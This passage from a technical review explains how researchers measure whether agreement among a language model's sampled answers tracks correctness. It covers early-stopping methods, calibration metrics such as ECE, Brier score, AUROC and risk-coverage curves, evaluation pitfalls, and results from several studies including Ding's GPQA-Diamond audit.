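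The *semantic consistency* score compares how often each answer appears in the neutral and adversarial branches. It is the sum of each answer's smaller count divided by the sum of each answer's larger count. If the neutral branch gives 25 three times and 40 once, and the adversarial branch gives each of them twice, the score is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.6.

The program also calculates the average confidence in each branch from the token probabilities. Its *confidence stability* score is e^(−3 × difference), so average confidences of 0.95 and 0.85 give 0.74. The final score is a weighted average of the answer and confidence scores. With a weight of 0.7 on the answers, the example scores 0.64, which is below both stopping thresholds (0.9 and 0.95), so the model would continue.

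With these thresholds and the weights that Cheng and colleagues chose, a single differing answer prevents a stop. But the score measures only whether the branches match each other. If both branches give 25 twice and 40 twice, the semantic consistency is 1, even though the model is evenly split between two answers.

Cheng and colleagues first used traces from a set of olympiad problems to check whether this kind of stability is related to correctness. When a trace led to a right answer, the two branches agreed more and more as the reasoning went on. When it led to a wrong answer, the branches remained unstable even late in the trace. The researchers then tested early stopping on mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond.

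| Model | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy with SABER | Tokens used, relative to full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.8% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.8% | 75.1% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 76.0% | 60.2% |

SABER used 30% to 40% fewer tokens with no loss of average accuracy, though Qwen3-8B dropped from 60.5% to 58.8% on AIME. The small gains in accuracy are less convincing than the savings because they may partly come from tuning. Cheng and colleagues chose the weight separately for different models and datasets. On the olympiad problems, Qwen3-8B scored 61.5% with the chosen weight of 0.3, 58.4% with a weight of 0.7, and 59.0% with full reasoning. Other ways of scoring the two branches were also competitive, which suggests that the challenge itself matters more than the exact formula.

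In the same tests, Dynasor, which stops when successive probes agree, lost 2.0 to 3.3 points of accuracy and saved 14% to 29% of the tokens. Mo and colleagues ran a released stopper from the same line of work at its default setting, and it lost 56 to 70 points and saved 77% to 90% of the tokens. The benchmarks overlap only partly, but the losses probably differ mainly because of how early each version stops. Mo and colleagues did not test SABER, so their negative result applies to repeated probes with the same wording, not to probes that challenge the model.

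Challenges can also use outside evidence. For each unanimous answer in *Unanimously Wrong*, the system searches for documents that support other answers and prompts the model to reconsider all eight samples. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. A change is therefore a warning sign, but the model keeps most of its wrong answers. Many of the changed answers will also have been right, because right answers are more common. MedQA had 100 wrong and 646 right answers, so rates of 20% and 4% would give about 20 changes from wrong answers and 26 from right ones.

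## How is a consensus measure tested on problems with known answers?

Researchers test a consensus measure by computing it for every problem in a set such as GPQA-Diamond, grading the model's answers against a key, and checking how well the scores match the grades. The result depends on which answer they grade and which statistic they use. Faults in the data can also make the measure look better or worse than it is.

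### What counts as being right?

A model gives many answers to each question, so there are at least three reasonable labels: whether the leading answer is right, whether one particular sample is right, and what fraction of all the samples the model could give would be right. That fraction is the model's *expected accuracy* on the question. The table compares the labels for two questions with the same leading share, 0.6.

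| Label | The correct answer has probability 0.6 | A wrong answer has probability 0.6, the correct one 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading answer | Right | Wrong |
| One random sample | Right 60% of the time | Right 10% of the time |
| Expected accuracy | 0.6 | 0.1 |

When the correct answer has probability 0.6, the share is a perfect estimate of expected accuracy, but it underestimates the chance that a vote over many samples picks the correct answer, which is close to 1.

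In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare a score's mean squared error against expected accuracy with its mean squared error against the correctness of a single response. They prove that if the score depends only on the question, the second error is larger by exactly the variance of correctness from sample to sample, averaged over the questions. For example, suppose a question's score and expected accuracy are both 0.6. The squared error against expected accuracy is zero. Against a single response, it is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the response is right and 0.6² = 0.36 if it is wrong. Since 60% of responses are right, the average is 0.24, which equals the variance, 0.6 × 0.4.

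The label should match the planned use. The researcher should grade the leading answer if the system returns the winner of a vote, or the displayed response if it shows the user just one. Expected accuracy is more useful for predicting how many attempts a question will need.

Expected accuracy also takes more samples to measure. Yang and colleagues drew 100 responses per question, which gives a margin of error of up to 0.10. Fresh samples are better than the ones that produced the leading answer's share, because reusing those makes the share equal the measured accuracy whenever the leading answer is right.

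This overlap may explain an odd pattern in Ding's results on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-4.1-mini with chain-of-thought prompting, the leading share had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the fraction of samples that were right, but only 0.38 with whether the leading answer was right. For the smaller gpt-4.1-nano, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.21, and only the second was distinguishable from zero. A higher share means more correct samples when the leading answer is right, but leaves room for fewer when it is wrong. The leading answer was right 58% of the time for gpt-4.1-mini with this prompting and 40% for gpt-4.1-nano, so the overlap would raise the correlation with the fraction of correct samples more for gpt-4.1-mini.

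The choice of correctness label can change which score ranks first. Yang and colleagues compared three other confidence scores, all computed from the question alone, on 21 combinations of model and problem set. In six combinations, the top score sometimes changed when they graded one random response per question instead of using expected accuracy. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, it changed in 12.3% of simulated tests.

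### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Suppose a model answers 100 problems with ten samples each, the researcher grades the leading answers, and the leading shares take only three values.

| Leading share | Problems | Leading answers that are right | Accuracy | Accuracy minus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | +0.10 |

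A *reliability diagram* plots the accuracy of each group against its score. If the score is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the points for 1.0 and 0.8 lie below the diagonal, so those shares overstate accuracy, and the point for 0.5 lies above it.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of problems in each group:

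ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

where N is the number of problems and n_b is the number in group b. In the example, it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.10. Taking absolute values stops overconfidence in one group from cancelling underconfidence in another. The average share is 0.84 and the overall accuracy is 0.78, so comparing only the averages would give a gap of 0.06.

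Scores that take many values have to be grouped into bins before the ECE is calculated. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) describes the two usual methods, bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of problems, and notes that neither is guaranteed to approach the true ECE as the test grows. Wide bins can hide errors. If the problems with shares of 0.8 and 0.5 fell into one bin, its average score would be 0.68 and its accuracy 0.66, and the ECE would drop from 0.10 to 0.06.

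Leaving out the bins causes a different problem. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) points out that the exact ECE is discontinuous. Suppose every problem has a score of 0.5 and half the answers are right, so the ECE is zero. If the right answers had scores of 0.501 and the wrong ones 0.499, the ECE would jump to about 0.5, because accuracy would be 1 at the first score and 0 at the second. This is less of a problem for the leading share, which has at most K possible values, so with enough problems each value can be its own bin.

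*Smooth ECE* replaces the bins with a moving average. For each problem, the program subtracts the score from the grade (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It then averages these differences over problems with similar scores, giving closer scores more weight, and adds up the absolute values of the averages across the whole range of scores. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the weights follow a bell curve, reflected at 0 and 1 to reduce distortion at the edges, and that the method normally chooses the curve's width automatically.

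*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* instead fixes the width at 0.05, which makes its results easier to compare with ordinary ECE that uses bins of that width. In the 100-problem example, this again gives about 0.10, since the three shares are too far apart for the smoothing to mix them. At this width, a smooth ECE of 0.10 guarantees that moving the scores by about 0.15 on average can make them perfectly calibrated, but an average move as small as 0.005 might be enough.

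### Brier score and AUROC

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between score and grade. It requires no bins, and a lower value is better. The five wrong answers with a share of 1.0 each add 1, and the 45 right ones add nothing. At a share of 0.8, each right answer adds 0.04 and each wrong one adds 0.64, for a total of 6.6. At 0.5, every answer adds 0.25, for a total of 5. The Brier score is therefore (5 + 6.6 + 5)/100 = 0.166.

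Wang, Song and colleagues made the Brier score their main measure because ECE is unreliable when most scores fall into one or two bins. They tested the 2023 model Mixtral-8×7B on GSM8K and compared the leading share with a rival score, the probability the model gave to "True" when asked about its own answer. The rival had a better ECE than the leading share (0.070 against 0.173) but a worse Brier score (0.201 against 0.156). The researchers attribute the rival's occasional low ECEs to scores concentrated in a few bins.

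Neither statistic isolates discrimination, which is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines it assuming no ties, but agreement scores have many. A tie normally counts as half a correct ranking.

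The example has 78 right answers and 22 wrong ones, which make 1,716 pairs. The right answer has the higher share in 933 pairs, the wrong answer in 273, and 510 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (933 + 255)/1,716, or about 0.69. It would be 0.54 if ties counted as failures and 0.84 if they counted as successes.

Papers disagree somewhat about whether AUROC or calibration matters more. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because agreement is coarse and depends on K, so its exact value may not mean much as a probability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't change when every score is inflated by the same amount. Both arguments seem right for different uses. AUROC is enough for deciding which answers a person should check first, but a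 user who wants to know the chance that an answer is wrong needs calibration.

### A calibrated score can be useless

The table compares the leading share with two other scores. One is a corrected version that replaces each share with the accuracy of its group. The other ignores the samples and gives every problem 0.78, the model's overall accuracy.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
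| Leading share (1.0, 0.8 or 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.166 | 0.69 |
| 0.78 for every problem | 0 | 0.172 | 0.50 |
| Corrected share (0.9, 0.7 or 0.6) | 0 | 0.156 | 0.69 |

The constant has perfect ECE but gives right and wrong answers the same score. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that constant predictions also count as well calibrated under smooth ECE. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC together. The corrected share has the best Brier score because it is calibrated and still ranks the answers, though a fair test of the correction needs problems that weren't used to fit it.

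The leading share's Brier score is only slightly better than the constant's, which shows why the score needs a baseline. On real data, the share can do worse than the baseline. Yang and colleagues tested it against expected accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, using 20 samples from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Its Brier score was 0.208, barely better than the 0.213 expected from random numbers between 0 and 1. By their figures, predicting the model's average accuracy, 0.44, for every question would have scored about 0.125.

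Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If answers with a share of 0.8 were right 95% of the time in algebra and 50% in geometry, their accuracy would be exactly 80% on a test with two algebra problems for every geometry problem. With equal numbers of each, it would be 72.5%, although neither the model nor the score would have changed.

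*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes another score that is calibrated but unhelpful. In its example, a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and each answer gets a score of 0.95 or 0.05 depending on whether its question is easy or hard. The score is perfectly calibrated and has a high AUROC across questions, but it cannot help choose between two answers to the same question. In the paper's weighted-voting experiments, the confidence score with the lowest ECE saved the fewest samples. The leading share is also one number per question, so its AUROC measures only how well it compares questions.

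### Accepting only some answers

A system that may decline to answer can accept answers in order of score, highest first, until the error rate becomes too high. A *risk-coverage curve* plots the error rate among accepted answers against coverage, the fraction of problems the system answers. In the example, accepting only answers with a share of 1.0 covers 50 problems with an error rate of 10%. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 covers 80 problems and raises the error rate to 17.5% (14 wrong answers). Accepting every answer raises it to 22%.

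The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. In the example, it is about 0.13 when tied problems are put in random order. A useless score would give 0.22, and a perfect one about 0.03. Even a perfect score can't bring AURC to zero here, because covering every problem means accepting the wrong answers too. AURC therefore depends on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of the score, which makes it a poor way to compare scores from different models. Some papers plot accuracy instead of error. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the area under that curve is one minus AURC.

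The curve is more informative than its area for choosing a threshold. It also shows how few thresholds a coarse score allows. In the example, no threshold on the leading share accepts exactly the best 60 problems, because 30 problems tie at 0.8.

### What can distort a test?

Small bins make a score look less calibrated than it is. Even if answers with a share of 0.5 were right half the time in the long run, the accuracy in a group of 20 would differ from 0.5 by about 0.09 on average, so the gap of 0.10 in the example could easily be chance. If all three shares were perfectly calibrated, this test would still give an average ECE of about 0.035.

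Scores are often at or near 1, especially for models that seldom vary their answers. In Ding's data, gpt-4.1 had a leading share of at least 0.8 in 77% of the results on GPQA-Diamond. Problems whose sampled answers all agree tie at a share of 1, so the share can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones, and the calibration error for these problems equals their error rate. More samples can separate some of them, because an answer with a probability of 0.9 will be unanimous in 43% of batches of eight but only 0.5% of batches of 50.

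Mistakes in the answer key distort the results most at high shares, because a good model's samples may agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. Suppose four of the five unanimous answers marked wrong in the example are right. Correcting the key lowers the ECE from 0.10 to 0.06 and raises the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.79. Ding found that a minority of GPQA-Diamond questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled, including one where the key is B but gpt-4.1 and three Claude models all chose D. This is another reason to read such questions by hand, though several models can also share a misconception.

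*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways checker errors can affect the result. Errors unrelated to the confidence score add noise and can pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but they don't systematically favour one score over another. If the errors are related to the score, they bias the comparison, and collecting more data doesn't remove the bias.

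Response length is the clearest example of how a grader's mistakes can bias the test. Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence scores with seven graders, using four models and four sets of questions. Some graders measured how many words a response shared with the reference answer, which tends to penalise long responses. Some confidence scores also fall as responses get longer, so they partly predict those graders' mistakes. Length alone did about as well as the proper confidence scores under several of the word-overlap and text-similarity graders, but it ranked last when language models were the judges. The language-model judges also agreed more closely with human labels on 450 responses.

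Exact matching of numbers or option letters mostly avoids this bias, but unparsed answers can bring it back. When measuring length, Althoubi counts responses that match no option as wrong, and these responses tend to be long. For Google's Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, the correlation between response length and failing to match an option was 0.475.

Length can also be a legitimate predictor of correctness, since models tend to write more on harder problems. On AMC, another set of competition mathematics problems, Althoubi found an AUROC of up to 0.965 for length alone. A new score should therefore beat length before anyone concludes that it measures something else. Althoubi's count of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" had an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance, after a correction for length.

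Missing scores can also make comparisons unfair. Ding compared the leading share with confidence that gpt-4.1-mini stated in words, on 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond. Stated confidence had the better AURC, 0.30 against 0.44, but the program could read it for only 39 of the questions, which Ding describes as a favourable subset. Both scores need to be tested on the same problems, and the number of missing scores needs to be reported.

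### Resampling by problem

Samples for the same problem are not independent tests of a confidence score. If a model nearly always repeats its answer, treating eight samples for each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions as 1,584 independent results makes the standard error almost three times too small.

The usual solution is a bootstrap that resamples whole problems. For the 100-problem example, the procedure is:

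1. Draw 100 problems at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the samples for each drawn problem together, and compute the AUROC or other statistic.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The interval for the AUROC of 0.69 runs from about 0.58 to 0.81, so a test of 100 problems with 22 wrong answers can't distinguish a mediocre score from a fairly good one. To compare two scores, the program should compute both on the same resampled problems and record the difference, because some sets of problems are easier for both.

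Ding's data have a second source of dependence because each of the 53 people who collected them ran many questions with their own prompts. Ding resampled people first, then questions within each person's results, and also resampled by question alone as a check. The choice made little difference for gpt-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, where the interval for the correlation between share and correctness was 0.07 to 0.33 with the first method and 0.09 to 0.32 with the second.

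### The guessing ceiling

On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses limit the AUROC that a score can reach. Althoubi derives this *guessing ceiling* from a simple model of how answers arise. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction g of the questions and guesses uniformly on the rest. If c is the chance of a lucky guess, its accuracy is

a = g + (1 − g)c

and solving for g gives g = (a − c)/(1 − c).

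Of the right answers, a fraction g/a come from knowledge and (1 − g)c/a from luck. The best possible score ranks every known answer above every wrong one. But nothing in the model's output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so a lucky guess beats a wrong answer only half the time. This gives

AUROC ≤ g/a + (1 − g)c/(2a)

Agreement had an AUROC of only 0.605 for Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond, but the estimated ceiling is about 0.735. The model's accuracy was 0.386 after Althoubi excluded responses that matched no option, and c is 0.25, so g is (0.386 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.18. Out of 100 questions, the model would answer about 18 correctly without guessing and another 20 or so by guessing, so luck would account for 53% of its correct answers. The ceiling is therefore 0.47 + 0.53/2.

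The same model reached 0.867 on MMLU-Pro, where its higher accuracy and the ten options put the ceiling at 0.980. The lower ceiling on GPQA-Diamond explains some of the difference between the two results. But the score for agreement was 45% of the way from 0.5 to the ceiling on GPQA-Diamond and 76% of the way on MMLU-Pro, so agreement was a weaker signal on the harder questions even after accounting for the ceilings.

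All 16 of Althoubi's multiple-choice results were below their ceilings, by at least 0.094. Althoubi argues that partial knowledge would only lower the ceiling. This is true when partial knowledge makes the model more likely than chance to be right, as when it rules out two options and guesses between the others, but not when misconceptions make it less likely than chance. For example, a model might know half the answers on a four-option test and always choose a tempting wrong option on the rest. The formula gives a ceiling of 0.83, but a score that could detect the misconceptions would reach 1, because none of the model's right answers are lucky. The ceiling is therefore a limit for models that either know the answer or guess uniformly, and only a rough guide for real models.

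## How closely does agreement track correctness in experiments?

In nearly every published test, answers with a higher leading share were more likely to be right, but how much more likely varied widely. In tests of models from 2024 and earlier, mostly on fairly easy problems, the leading share was a better confidence score than the alternatives. On harder problems, answers that nearly all the samples agreed on have been wrong about half the time.

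### Early tests

In 2024, Wang, Song and colleagues compared three consensus measures with three other confidence scores. They drew 16 samples per question on GSM8K and on MathQA, a set of 2,985 word problems with five options each. Two of the other scores were averages of the model's token probabilities, one over the whole response and one over the final answer only. The third was p(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when judging its own answer. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better), averaged over the four Mistral models in the study.

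| Confidence score | GSM8K | MathQA |
|---|---|---|
| Leading share | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Class-count score | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Pairwise win rate | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| p(True) | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Token probability, whole response | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Token probability, final answer | 0.37 | 0.31 |

The share of samples that gave the most common answer tracked correctness well on both GSM8K and MathQA. A score based on the number of different answers did equally well on GSM8K, but on MathQA it was no better than p(True), because the multiple-choice options limit how many different answers can appear.

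The scores ranked differently by calibration error, apparently because the share was too low on GSM8K and too high on MathQA. The pairwise win rate is never higher than the share, and the class-count score is at most 1/16 lower than the share. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the calibration error was 0.25 for the win rate, 0.15 for the share and 0.09 for the class count, so the higher scores were better calibrated. On MathQA the ranking reversed, with errors of 0.05, 0.09 and 0.33 respectively. This is probably because wrong answers to open questions vary widely, so the right answer can win with a modest share, while wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are concentrated on a few options.

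Lyu and colleagues tested eleven models on nine datasets, covering mathematics, questions that combine several facts, planning, and reasoning about relationships. They drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4 and compared the leading share, the margin and normalised-entropy consensus. The next table gives Brier scores for seven of the models, averaged over the four task types and five prompt styles. The last column gives the Brier score of the best other measure tested on each model, such as token probability or confidence stated in words.

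| Model | Leading share | Margin | Normalised entropy | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.232 | 0.235 | 0.241 | 0.474 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.324 |
| Olmo-7B, tuned on instructions and human preferences | 0.268 | 0.259 | 0.253 | 0.523 |

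The share was the best measure for seven of the eleven models, the margin for two, and entropy for two. Which of these three consensus measures was used mattered much less than whether one of them was used instead of another score. Lyu and colleagues recommend the margin or entropy for models trained on human preferences and the share for the rest. They warn that some of their comparisons, including the one about preference training, depend on a single pair of models.

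The comparison looks less favourable next to a trivial baseline that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, which produces a Brier score of 0.25. LLaMA-7B's 0.232 is only slightly better, and all three measures scored worse than 0.25 on the fully tuned Olmo model. Token probability, the only alternative that Lyu and colleagues tested on the open models, usually did so poorly that beating it proves little. GPT-4's 0.119 is more impressive, but some of it may come from accuracy alone, since a constant confidence of 0.85 scores 0.13 for a model that is right 85% of the time.

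In tests with GPT-3.5-turbo, three to five samples gave a much better estimate than one, and the Brier score mostly stopped improving after 15 to 20 samples.

### Ding's audit

Ding's July 2026 audit used harder questions, from GPQA-Diamond and AIME. The 53 participants produced 5,300 results of 50 samples each, or 265,000 samples. Each participant ran the same questions under two conditions. Some compared gpt-4.1-nano with the larger gpt-4.1-mini, some compared gpt-4.1-mini with and without chain-of-thought prompting, and the rest compared gpt-4.1-mini with the full gpt-4.1.

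Ding's main statistic is the Spearman rank correlation between the leading share and whether the leading answer was right, which is zero if the two are unrelated. All twelve correlations were positive, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. The maximum possible correlation is usually below 1 because correctness has only two values. If half the answers are right and no shares tie, even a perfect ranking gives 0.87. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* analysed the same data and found AUROCs from 0.61, which is barely useful, to 0.85, which is fairly good.

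| Model | Average share, GPQA | Leading answers right, GPQA | Rank correlation, GPQA | Rank correlation, AIME | Calibration error, GPQA | Wrong when share is at least 0.8, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (three groups) | 0.80 to 0.83 | 51% to 52% | 0.26 to 0.35 | 0.52 to 0.59 | 0.30 to 0.33 | 36% to 43% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, chain of thought | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 28% |
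| gpt-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 48% |

The full gpt-4.1's sampled answers agreed with each other the most, but their agreement was the least informative about correctness. When the leading answer's share was at least 0.8 on GPQA-Diamond, that answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% interval 40% to 56%). Judging from the other figures, it was wrong about 65% of the time at lower shares, so a high share made the answer only modestly more likely to be correct. For gpt-4.1-mini with chain-of-thought prompting, the error rate was 28% at high shares and about 62% at lower ones.

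Used as the probability that the leading answer is correct, the raw share did worse on GPQA-Diamond than a constant confidence of 0.5, which would give a Brier score of 0.25. The share's Brier score ranged from 0.26 to 0.42 across the six groups of results. The share was also badly calibrated for gpt-4.1 on AIME, with a calibration error of 0.30, because the leading answer was right only 17% of the time.

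On these questions, gpt-4.1 was no more accurate than gpt-4.1-mini, so the audit shows that a larger model can repeat itself more without being right more often. It doesn't show that calibration gets worse as accuracy improves, which would contradict the two earlier studies' finding that stronger models were better calibrated.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of single samples by about 7 percentage points on both problem sets. It had less effect on how well the share predicted correctness. The rank correlation rose by 0.12 on GPQA-Diamond, though the interval included zero, and by 0.03 on AIME.

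Many of the confident errors also recurred when different people ran the same question, so rewording the prompt often wouldn't fix them. Ding counted a result as confidently wrong if the share was at least 0.8 and at most 30% of the samples were right. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the questions for every participant who ran them, and on 50% for at least one participant.

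The data have several weaknesses, since the prompts varied, the model versions weren't recorded, and the students may have shared code. To check the main result, Ding repeated the comparison of gpt-4.1 with gpt-4.1-mini using fixed versions, one standard prompt, 48 GPQA-Diamond questions and 20 samples each. Both models were right on 48% of the questions, but the average share was 0.89 for gpt-4.1 and 0.82 for gpt-4.1-mini. The calibration error was again higher for gpt-4.1 (0.41 against 0.34) and the rank correlation lower (0.35 against 0.41), but these differences were too small to be reliable with so few questions. The doubtful answer keys also account for some of the apparent confident errors.

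### Shuffled options and Claude models

Agreement on a multiple-choice question can come from a bias toward a position in the list as well as from knowledge. Ding ran 48 GPQA-Diamond questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders, drawing 50 samples each time. After shuffling, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50% to 29% for gpt-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1. The most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of gpt-4.1-mini's questions and 56% of gpt-4.1's. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.

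The drop for gpt-4.1-mini is surprisingly large, ending close to the 25% expected from blind guessing, but the confidence intervals before and after shuffling overlap. Even so, the test shows a problem with the usual method of giving every sample the options in the same order. A position preference then pushes all the samples towards the same letter and raises the share that agree. Shuffling the options separately for each sample and counting answers by content would make that preference show up as disagreement.

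Ding also tested three Claude models on 48 GPQA-Diamond questions, with ten samples per question and no control over the temperature.

| Model | Rank correlation (95% interval) | Wrong when share is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.29 (0.00 to 0.57) | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 (0.54 to 0.90) | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.44 (0.19 to 0.67) | 36% |

Opus, the top model of the three, had the highest average share (0.94) and the worst calibration. Ding sees this as the same pattern found in the gpt-4.1 family. The support is weak, because Opus got only about two fewer questions right than Sonnet and the intervals for their correlations overlap. Sonnet's 0.74 may be more useful, since it shows that agreement can be a strong signal on the same type of question where it did poorly for gpt-4.1.

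Different models also shared some errors. When gpt-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 67% of the time for Haiku, 71% for Sonnet and 50% for Opus. Each model's letter preferences alone would have produced matches 27% to 38% of the time. These percentages come from only 12 to 15 questions per model, and the difference for Opus could be chance. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions they had in common, so agreement between different companies' models doesn't prove that an answer is correct either.

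### Agreement or stated confidence?

Asking a model how confident it is takes less compute than drawing many samples, so the share of samples that agree needs to track correctness better to justify the extra compute. Ding compared the share, stated confidence and p(True) for gpt-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA-Diamond questions. Their rank correlations with correctness were 0.31, 0.21 and 0.19, respectively, but the intervals were too wide to show which was best. On AIME, the program could read the stated confidence for only 3 of 50 questions.

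Averaging the ranks of the signals gave by far the lowest calibration error, 0.13, compared with 0.30 for the share. Part of this advantage may be coincidence, because ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average about 0.5, and gpt-4.1-mini is right on about half of the GPQA-Diamond questions.

Two larger studies found opposite results. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* tested five commercial models with 50 samples per question on three sets of open questions: SimpleQA (short facts), PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). The leading share had a lower calibration error than stated confidence in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. The next table shows the results for two of the sets.

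| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: error of share | SimpleQA: error of stated confidence | Humanity's Last Exam: accuracy | Humanity's Last Exam: error of share | Humanity's Last Exam: error of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.20 | 0.52 | 10% | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.35 | 0.20 | 21% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.18 | 0.38 | 15% | 0.54 | 0.79 |
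| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 0.36 | 0.61 | 7% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.52 | 0.60 | 5% | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The share was usually better calibrated than stated confidence, but its errors were still large. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average share of 0.84 on SimpleQA but was right only 48% of the time, and in this case its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy. The comparison may be slightly unfair to stated confidence, because the researchers counted any response without a readable figure as 100% confident. They also chose the answer with half the samples and measured its share in the other half. This never increased the calibration error and reduced it by at most 0.02, so most of the error came from the models' answer distributions and very little from having too few samples.

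*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tested how well agreement and stated confidence separate correct answers from wrong ones, using three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. Stated confidence usually did better. With several samples, agreement is the share that gave the most common answer, and stated confidence is averaged over the samples that gave that answer. The combined score is the plain average of the two. The table gives average AUROCs.

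| Subject | Share, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Science and related subjects | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

With eight samples, stated confidence beat the share on 13 of the 17 tasks. The exceptions were AIME, physics, engineering and law. With only two samples, the combined score had a better average in every subject area than either signal alone with eight. The weights barely mattered, as long as neither was zero.

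These findings are compatible, because one study measured calibration and the other discrimination. Combining the signals probably helps because their errors differ. With two samples, the share can only be 0.5 or 1, and stated confidence can separate answers with the same share. As the number of samples increased, the signals became more correlated and combining them helped less.

With only a few samples, asking for a confidence figure in each one and averaging it with the share of samples that agree seems to be the best choice. The evidence for this comes from three mid-sized open models, and in Ding's data some models don't reliably give a readable confidence figure.

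### Saving samples and choosing a model

Ding also used the collected samples to simulate two practical uses of agreement. In one, the program stopped sampling once the answers showed a consensus. It used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate for the leading answer. For gpt-4.1-mini with chain-of-thought prompting, it used 82% fewer samples. Agreement works well here because the program only has to predict which answer would win the full vote, not whether that answer is right.

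The other simulation sent questions with a low share to a more expensive model. The accuracies below appear to be averages over both problem sets, although Ding labels them GPQA-Diamond results.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always use gpt-4.1-nano | 30% |
| Always use gpt-4.1-mini | 40% |
| Always use gpt-4.1 | 33% |
| Send low-share questions to a larger model | 30% to 36% |
| Send random questions to a larger model | 30% to 34% |
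| Always pick a model that is right, if there is one | 44% |

Using the share to choose which questions to send to gpt-4.1 was slightly better than choosing them at random, but always using gpt-4.1-mini was better than both. Routing failed mostly because gpt-4.1 was less accurate than gpt-4.1-mini, so sending it hard questions couldn't help much, however well the share identified them. A fairer test would use an expensive model that does clearly better on the questions it receives.

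### Why do the studies disagree?

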